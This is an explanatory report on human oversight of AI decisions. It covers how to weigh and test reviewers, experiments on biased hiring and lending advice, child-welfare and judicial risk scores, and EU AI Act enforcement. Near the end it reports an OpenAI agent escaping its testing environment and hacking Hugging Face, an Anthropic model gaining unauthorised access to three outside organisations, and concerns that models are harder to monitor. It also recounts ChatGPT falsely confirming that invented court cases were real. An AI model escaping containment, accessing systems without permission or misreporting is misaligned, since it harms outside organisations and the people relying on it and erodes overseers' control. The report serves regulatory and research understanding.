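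The calculation assumes that each output has a right answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair. Suppose a tool invites 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. It fails a standard that requires equal selection rates, but may pass one that requires equal treatment of equally qualified people. Until the organisation chooses a standard, nobody can say which outputs the reviewer should have reversed.

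### When some errors cost more

So far every error has counted the same. Let a missed error cost c times as much as a wrongly reversed correct output. The condition then becomes

c·h·p > f·(1−p).

Suppose the 1,000 cases are all refusals of a benefit. A missed error leaves an entitled family without money, while a wrong reversal pays someone who is not entitled to it. Suppose also that a missed error is five times as bad, so it counts as 5 units of harm and a wrong reversal counts as 1. Without review, the 50 errors do 250 units of harm. With review, the 20 missed errors do 100 and the 95 wrong reversals do 95, for a total of 195. Review is then worthwhile even though it produces more errors. It breaks even when a missed error is about 3.2 times as bad as a wrong reversal (95/30).

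If the reviewer checks approvals instead, the weights swap, because a wrong reversal takes money from an entitled family. If that is five times as bad as missing an overpayment, f has to be below about 0.6%. The same reviewer, with the same error rates, can therefore be useful for checking refusals but harmful for checking approvals.

Setting c is a policy judgement, and reviewers need to know what value was chosen. The EDPS suggests telling them which kind of error to watch for. It contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer, which may kill the patient.

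### What 30 seconds a case allows

If a deployer says that one person reviews 1,000 cases a day, an authority can tell from that figure alone that the reviewer has no time to telephone anyone or read a long file. Even at 30 seconds each, 1,000 cases take 8 hours and 20 minutes, more than a full working day without a break. At five minutes each, they would take over 83 hours, or more than two working weeks.

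Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, set an even tighter limit, giving 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, but soon concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. On reflection, they preferred to focus on certain answers, such as those with zero or full marks and those where a student had narrowly failed. One wanted to start where the AI was least confident. Two of the four groups then designed a screen without an accept-or-reject choice for each test, so that users would not slip back into ordinary grading. The workshops recorded what graders wanted from an interface, which may differ from what would help them catch errors.

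Selection can still help a great deal in principle, because it raises p. If the 100 least certain of the 1,000 cases contained 30 of the 50 errors, the reviewer from the example would correct 60% of those 30 errors (18) and wrongly change 10% of the 70 correct decisions (7), reducing the total number of errors from 50 to 39. The reviewer could also spend five minutes on each case within the same 8 hours and 20 minutes, which might improve both rates.

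The other 20 errors are in the 900 cases that nobody reviews. If the system gives wrong outputs with high confidence for one group of people, that group's cases may never reach a reviewer, so a deployer that selects cases this way also needs to check a random sample of the rest.

### How an authority could test reviewers

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of tests, from checklists to studies of reviewers at work. An auditor with a checklist confirms, for example, that the reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists. Researchers who study reviewers at work measure whether they detect errors and override the right outputs. A checklist costs little, but it doesn't test how reviewers use their authority. Poland's employment services could have ticked the box for authority to override.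 Watching reviewers takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the system or the staff change.

Planted errors are the most direct way to estimate h. X-ray security screening already uses them: software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener immediately whether they spotted each one. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests for automated decisions, with records of accuracy and speed, provided they do not affect real people or disrupt the reviewers' work. To estimate f, an authority would also need to include outputs known to be right. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

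Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. If the same reviewer wrongly reverses 3 of 100 right outputs, f, the rate of wrong reversals, could be between 0.6% and 8.5%, so the test can't show whether it is above or below the 3.2% limit in the example. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the tester can only imitate failures the developer has already found.

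Override rates are much easier to collect, but they mix h and f. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question whether the officers exercised independent judgement. The suspicion is reasonable, but the figure is not enough to confirm it. If a system were wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, but so would a reviewer who reversed one output in twenty at random. In 1,000 cases, the random reviewer would correct two or three errors and add about 47. Override rates are more useful as a warning, for instance when a reviewer has not disagreed once in several thousand cases.

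Outcome checks compare final decisions with what should have happened. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of the decision logs as an example sample size, and recommends including both positive and negative decisions. That matters in hiring, where the ICO found that rejected candidates may get much less attention than successful ones. A 10% sample of the 1,000 cases would contain about five wrong outputs, too few to tell a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 30%. The check also comes after the decisions have taken effect. Often nobody learns the true outcome, because a rejected applicant never does the job. The auditor then has to ask another expert to judge the file without seeing the score or the first decision, and the two experts may disagree.

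An authority could also compare how reviewers decide with and without the system. If reviewers record their own view before they see the output, the authority can measure how often the output changes their minds. This measures the system's influence, which may improve their decisions. Testing reviewers without the system can also reveal whether they are losing the skills they need to check it, a danger that Gaube and colleagues consider a central dilemma of oversight.

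Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing actual performance where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a deployer can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. An authority could make this harder by requiring the deployer to state in advance how many errors its reviewers should catch, how many correct outputs they may wrongly change, and how it weighs the two against each other. The deployer would also have to keep each original output with the final decision, even where the reviewer agreed, because a log of overrides alone leaves out every error the reviewer missed.

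## Do human reviewers catch biased and mistaken outputs?

Human reviewers catch some wrong outputs, especially when they know something about a case that the system does not. The evidence that they correct bias is weaker. In two experiments, people who received biased advice made choices biased in the same direction, and in one of them this happened even though they rejected almost half of the strongest recommendations. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in the United States handled faulty risk scores better. Judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, but doing so frequently fails to improve their decisions.

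### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals who hire or lend would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany in February 2023 to serve as applicants whose performance they could measure. As a proxy for work, the applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. As a proxy for creditworthiness, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

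The researchers used the results to train a "generic" and a "fair" version of a hiring model and of a lending model. All four models used an applicant's age, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic versions also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. "Fair" meant only that the researchers had removed gender and nationality as inputs, after they tried software for reducing bias and could not get satisfactory results for both at the same time.

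Between June and August 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic AI. The advice was a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and lenders received what the borrower they chose had paid back.

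The professionals took little notice of either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the largest gap possible, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two equally fair. People who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more often than others did.

Ignoring the advice cost them money. The table gives average results from the researchers' full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

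| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and access to AI did not improve their choices.

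They also had their own biases. On average, those who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although the bankers among them showed no significant preference by gender or nationality. With the fair AI, the gap between men and women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. German professionals disfavoured Italians as much with the fair AI as without it. An AI that leaves nationality out of its grades does not stop people from acting on a preference they already have.

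The generic AI pushed choices towards Germans and men. Discrimination against Italians grew, especially among Italian professionals, who had not disfavoured their compatriots when they decided alone. The two publications differ on gender. According to the 2024 paper, the generic AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. According to the 2025 report's pooled analysis, gender discrimination fell because the AI's bias towards men offset the professionals' preference for women, and the reversal occurred among male professionals in particular. The generic AI moved choices towards men in both publications, but it is less certain whether women as a whole ended up at a disadvantage.

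### How rejected advice still changed the choices

People can reject much of the advice they receive and still be swayed by it, because advice that always pushes in the same direction only has to shift the odds slightly. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman in 1,000 pairs, and that without AI they would choose the woman 52% of the time and the man 48%. An AI then recommends the man in 900 pairs and the woman in 100, and each recommendation makes recruiters five percentage points more likely to choose that person. They now choose the man in 53% of the 900 pairs and 43% of the 100, or 477 + 43 = 520 pairs in total. The AI has turned a slight preference for women into an equally slight preference for men, even though the recruiters rejected 466 of its 1,000 recommendations.

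Most of those 466 rejections had nothing to do with the AI's bias, though an authority might mistake them for vigorous oversight. They mostly reflected reviewers' personal tastes. Disagreements of that kind largely cancel out over many decisions, but the AI's preference for men does not.

In the real experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues controlled for the applicants' characteristics and found that a better grade from the AI still raised an applicant's chances of being chosen, so the professionals were not just agreeing with the AI by coincidence. They also compared the choices with preferences the professionals had stated at the start. Someone who said they preferred men, for example, was more likely to choose men, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. The AI's influence therefore came on top of people's own biases instead of replacing them. The stable link also eases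 the worry that prejudiced people could use a fair AI's grades as a baseline to discriminate more precisely.

### What the experiment leaves open

Under the payment rule, professionals who refused to discriminate gave up money, because the applicants recommended by the generic AI performed best. A bank's loan officer may face the same pressure, but a reviewer told by their employer to prevent discrimination would face less of it, or none. The generic AI's advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. They acknowledge that this may overstate how well the models would work on other people.

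The experiment's task, adding up numbers, is a poor substitute for most jobs, and its profiles described each person by only six characteristics. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the generic AI the same information, so nobody could correct a grade by checking a reference or asking a question. Participants made 12 choices without learning how any turned out. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which way biased advice pushes people than of how far it would push them in a real office.

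The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. The views of 13 volunteers cannot be generalized to the whole group, but they suggest that a warning about discrimination had so little effect because it described what the AI might do but not what their employer wanted them to do about it.

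### CV screening with racially biased advice

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 participants came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and did not need to have worked in hiring. In each screening task, they saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications for the job. Names and membership of organisations such as a "Black Student Union" signalled each man's race.

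Participants first screened candidates without AI, then with three sets of simulated recommendations in random order. One set was balanced. Another was moderately biased, at rates the researchers derived from three real language models. The most extreme set recommended both candidates of one group and neither of the other. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers told participants they were studying whether the AI's recommendations were similar to people's and made decisions more efficient.

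For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, 49% of shortlists had a White majority, both when participants had no AI and when its advice was balanced. The share rose to 75% when the advice moderately favoured White candidates and to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates. It fell to 25% when the advice moderately favoured the other group and to 9% when the AI recommended only that group. With moderately biased advice, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

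The 90% figure refers to shortlists, not people. Each valid shortlist had three of the four qualified candidates, so it always contained two from one group and one from the other. White candidates' share of the places therefore rose from about 50% to 63%. That is a large shift for equally qualified applicants, but smaller than readers might infer from the 90% figure.

The advice was also easy to follow because the candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use it as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. The study does not show that people would follow a biased AI's advice when another candidate was clearly better. However, employers often have several suitable applicants for one job, and discrimination can happen in these close cases.

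The AI's advice influenced even participants who thought poorly of it. Among those who called its quality poor, the probability of choosing a White majority for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. People who said the recommendations had been unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when extreme bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it ran against those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias. If so, training reviewers only on well-known stereotypes would not prepare them for a model that has learned an unusual one.

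The study also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs and others afterwards. This test, common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly people pair social groups with ideas such as high or low status. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and people's scores did not predict their choices. These results warrant further research but do not yet justify relying on such training.

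The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 completed tasks because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations. The first exclusion removed some of the least attentive work, which a real employer could not do.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject outputs that would have improved their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews both and divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning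 light came on.

Whether people rely on an algorithm too much or too little seems to depend partly on the task. Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a machine, where people could in principle establish the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts of what someone will do, and even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong. People who see an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it, although their own forecasts are worse. They are more willing to use it if they have some control over its output.

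The division is loose. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, and the research covered forecasting too. The findings of the hiring studies also differ. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their professionals showed algorithm aversion, while Wilson and colleagues' participants largely copied the AI.

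Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, so the same person can show both tendencies. Gaudeul and colleagues built on earlier research into this problem, including two experiments in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias in either experiment. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

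An average can hide selective adherence. A reviewer might catch 80% of wrongly negative outputs about one group but only 40% of those about another. If both groups receive equal numbers of such outputs, the reviewer catches 60% overall, which may look respectable, but a mistake about someone in the second group is three times as likely to stand (60% against 20%). An authority that tests reviewers with planted errors can detect this difference only if it varies which group the errors affect.

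### The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that reviewers can spot wrong outputs comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave a tool to the staff who decide whether to investigate calls about possible child neglect or abuse. The tool uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely to be reported again. It shows staff the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more for any child, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

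Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so staff had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required the supervisor's approval. They had the advantage of hearing the call and could look at the records themselves.

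The study examined real cases in a real workplace, which makes its result more persuasive than that of a laboratory exercise. It shows that staff could to some extent tell faulty scores from properly calculated ones. It does not establish that their overrides made children safer, because the recalculated score is only what the tool should have displayed and does not measure whether a child was in danger. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so the study is only a mild test of what happens when a system fails badly.

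De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed racial and socio-economic disparities. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues found that staff overrides in the same county had made a racial gap smaller than it would have been if the county had acted on the tool's scores alone. These findings can both be true because the first compares disparities with those before the county bought the tool, while the second compares them with what the tool would have produced alone.

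### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear at trial. Supporters expected the scores to reduce incarceration sharply. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review, studies have found either no effect or a much smaller reduction, largely because judges vary widely in how closely they follow the scores.

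Those differences can create bias even if every judge uses the same tool. In one study in the review, the racial gap in incarceration widened after a risk score came into use, because judges in counties with a larger White population followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. An audit of the software alone would have missed these differences in how judges used it.

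Judges can also correct errors in only one direction. The review describes research in Maryland on sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated by hand. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discount those that were mistakenly too harsh.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm would have, while a small minority did better. An average over all judges doesn't show that minority, and banning overrides would stop them from improving on the algorithm's decisions. It would make more sense to find out which judges improve on the algorithm and what they do differently.

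An override can make a forecast less accurate without being a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores at sentencing and found that they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Many judges regard youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less culpable. A lenient judge may therefore have weighed the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more, even if the decision looks like an error when judged only by reoffending.

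*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most sceptical paper in this literature. Green surveyed 41 laws and official guidance documents and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies require. He would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they use it. He also argues that a nominal check can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers blame junior staff. The Allegheny results show that reviewers sometimes notice errors, but they are weaker evidence against Green's claim about reliability, since staff who notice some faulty scores may still miss many others.

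### Mistakes in medicine and law

Right answers are clearer in medicine than in hiring or sentencing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a ruptured knee ligament on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with assistance.

That percentage is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all cases, and it leaves out the errors that the AI helped them avoid. Suppose clinicians make 200 errors in 1,000 scans when they work alone and 110 when they use AI, including 50 from accepting its wrong advice. Automation bias then accounts for 45.5% of the remaining errors, even though the AI has cut the total by almost half. The percentage does show where further improvement could come from, because clinicians who rejected the wrong advice in those 50 cases, without also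 rejecting good advice, would make only 60 errors.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve on the better party's results when that party was the person, and to worsen them when it was the AI. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also judge when to trust advice about it. This pattern is a problem for oversight because organisations usually adopt a system believing that it outperforms their staff.

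Lawyers have missed errors that take no special skill to find. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings.

A search in a legal database would have exposed the invented decisions within minutes. The lawyer had the authority, the training and a professional duty to check, but relied on the system that had invented the decisions to check whether they were real. Such cases show that a qualified reviewer's signature does not guarantee that anyone compared the output with an independent source. They cannot be used to estimate how often lawyers miss false citations, because nobody counts the ones lawyers remove before filing.

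### Why the results differ

Extra information, beyond the score and the data behind it, seems to matter most. Allegheny's staff had heard the caller, so they could recognise a score that did not fit the case. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw only characteristics that the generic AI had already taken into account, so when they departed from its advice they had little basis for doing so except their own preferences. An employer that shows its reviewers only a score and the data behind it puts them in much the same position. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not establish that the phone calls caused the better result, but the explanation fits both studies. It also fits the case of the lawyers, who could easily have looked at the extra information but did not.

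Lack of feedback is a plausible second reason, although none of these studies isolates its effect. A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant the AI recommended may never find out, because that applicant never does the job. EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre team behind the experiment, recommends in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. But if they hear about every mistake the AI makes and not about their own, they may learn to distrust advice that is better than their judgement.

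Time pressure probably helps explain why Wilson and colleagues' participants copied the AI so closely. They had less than a minute for each CV, and earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. But Wilson and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study cannot show whether more time would have helped. With equally qualified candidates, participants might have looked for a tie-breaker even if they had unlimited time.

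More time would not help a reviewer who agrees with the system's bias, because such a reviewer has no reason to see the output as wrong. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the AI that favoured men swayed men more than women, and the one that favoured Germans left German professionals' existing preference in place. According to the research De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people can be less prone to automation bias when they know they will have to justify their decisions to others. Whether this also restrains prejudice depends on who they must answer to, because a manager who shares the reviewer's preference may accept a justification that a rejected applicant would not.

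## What powers can an authority use over a developer?

When a reviewer misses a fault in a hiring tool, the fault stays in the software and affects the next applicant and applicants at every other company that bought the tool. An authority with power over the developer can make it change the software.

In the EU, the AI Act lets authorities demand documents, inspect offices, test models, order corrections, take products off the market and impose fines. Authorities use nearly all of these powers after a product is released. Before release, developers mostly check their own work, and the duty to do so for high-risk systems starts only in December 2027. The United States has no such federal law, so when the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, it relied on a general ban on unfair business practices.

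### Who supervises which developer?

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale there. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and some of the systems built on them, across the EU. The table follows the division of work in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and in the amended Act.

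| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Any other AI system | National authority |
| An organisation that uses another company's system | National authority |
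| A system used by an EU institution | EDPS |

Suppose a start-up builds a CV-ranking tool on a model it licenses from a larger company. A national authority supervises the start-up, and the AI Office supervises the larger company's model. If the larger company sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. In either case, a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool. The data protection authority can also still enforce the GDPR, as the Dutch authority did against Uber.

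The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 so that the AI Office also supervises a system if one company in a group trained the model and another company in the same group built the system. A group therefore cannot move its chatbot to a national authority by putting it in a separate subsidiary. Other authorities still supervise some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, courts and products under EU safety law, even if one company built both the model and the system.

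The very large platforms and search engines are those the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. That law already requires them to assess their risks and undergo audits, and the AI Office is to start from the resulting documents. However, authorities may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A platform that refuses could therefore make the AI Office ask again for evidence that Commission officials already have.

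A national authority that suspects a developer supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to investigate. The Office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not.

### When do the duties start?

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the regulation from the Digital Omnibus and hurried it through so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. The main reasons they gave for the delay were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

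Many existing systems will remain exempt after the delay ends. If a developer lawfully sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling a single copy before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. Developers therefore have a reason to release early, and perhaps to put off a redesign that would remove a source of bias but also end the exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

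The delay does not affect general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* makes the same point about the Office's powers to request information, test models and demand changes.

### Before release

From December 2027, the developer of a new CV-ranking tool will have to identify the risks the tool poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and then test the tool. The developer must record this work in technical documentation, which also describes how accurate the tool is for the groups of people it will assess and how a reviewer can oversee it under Article 14.

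The next step is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers do this themselves for hiring, credit and most other listed uses. Among those uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a check by an outside organisation, called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices can also need one. The developer pays the notified body, even when the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf. That could make a notified body reluctant to fail a customer, although the Commission can take the work away from one that does it badly.

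The developer then signs a declaration that the system complies and, for most listed uses, registers it in an EU database. An authority can learn from the registration that the system exists, who sells it and what it is for. The developer keeps the risk assessment and the documentation until somebody asks for them, so officials might not read a superficial assessment until something goes wrong.

Even so, the paperwork is useful later because it documents what the developer knew at the time. Having to keep records also makes it harder for a developer to leave gaps like those the Dutch investigators found.

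A developer can also avoid scrutiny by arguing that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer makes this judgement itself, but it must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to a national authority on request. The July amendment kept this registration but reduced the information it must contain. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, so the seller of a CV-ranking tool that scores applicants should not be able to use it.

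Developers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's AI Act help site, these developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing such a model. The Office can therefore learn about a model before the public does.

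An authority still gets its information from the developer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that several organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers raised this in an open letter to EU leaders. They point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example by verifying evaluation results.

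### Incident reports and complaints

Once a high-risk system is on the market, its developer must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. Under Article 73, the developer must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's copy of the rules. Developers under the AI Office's supervision report to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

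Incident reporting works better for accidents than for bias. A crash happens at a known time and place, and somebody is likely to notice it. If a hiring tool gives women slightly lower scores, each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the developer may never see the outcomes because its customers hold them. A developer that does not look for such a pattern will have nothing to report. It can also argue that a customer's settings caused the problem, which delays when it has to accept that its own system was involved.

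Complaints can fill some of the gap. In summer 2026 the AI Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and a complaint tool for anyone who suspects that a developer of systems it supervises has broken the Act. It also set up a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for uncovering bias, since an engineer may have seen internal test results that a rejected applicant has no access to.

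### Information requests and inspections

An authority that suspects a problem can ask the developer for documents. For a high-risk system, it can ask for the technical documentation and the training and testing data. It can ask for the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and its other checks were not enough.

When the AI Office investigates an AI system, it can request information from a company by "simple request" or "by decision". The company may decline to answer a simple request, but any information it gives must be correct and not misleading. A request by decision is compulsory, and if the company does not answer, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €20 billion a year would face up to about €2.7 million a day.

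A developer can still comply slowly, read the question narrowly, or send so much material that officials struggle to find what matters. An untrue answer can be worse, because the authority may stop looking. The Dutch tax authority's wrong or incomplete reply about second nationalities went uncorrected for 21 months. Under the AI Act, a large company that gives misleading answers about a system can be fined up to 1% of its turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

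Inspections let the AI Office rely less on a company's written answers. Its staff can enter the company's premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. The police can help if the company resists. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The Office can also order a company to keep relevant data, which could prevent deletions like the one in the Dutch case.

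The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. If a developer trains its models in California and has a sales office in Dublin, inspectors can search the sales office but may find few people there who know how the system works. They can also inspect remotely or order the company to give access to the system and explain it, but both depend more on the company's cooperation.

### The first information requests

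The AI Office has already started requesting information from providers of general-purpose models. Press reports date its first requests to both August and September 2026, but these appear to be the same letters. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the Office gained its enforcement powers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name them, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said only that they were located across the world.

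Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company would be unwise to treat them as optional, because the rules for models allow the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply with an information request, and the list of punishable acts contains no exception for simple requests.

The letters mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in The Star. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, adds cybersecurity. Neither article mentions bias or false outputs, but the spokesman's "mostly" suggests that the letters may have covered other subjects. Developers of the most advanced models also received questions about their systemic-risk duties, which cover threats to fundamental rights.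 Some of those questions may have concerned discrimination, but no public Commission statement shows this.

By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office had written to both companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had first relied on documents the companies disclosed voluntarily, but found these insufficient and sent the requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

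Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a product is released, which favours the companies. But developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission while they are still building them, so at least some duties apply before release. The answer also matters for bias, because a developer that keeps a model in testing longer might also keep its test results from the Office longer.

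In November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Requests like these come before any formal investigation, so they do not mean the Commission has found a violation.

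### Testing a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. The Office may check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, but only if the information it requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks in the most advanced models, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A developer of a less advanced model can therefore probably avoid a test by answering the Office's requests fully.

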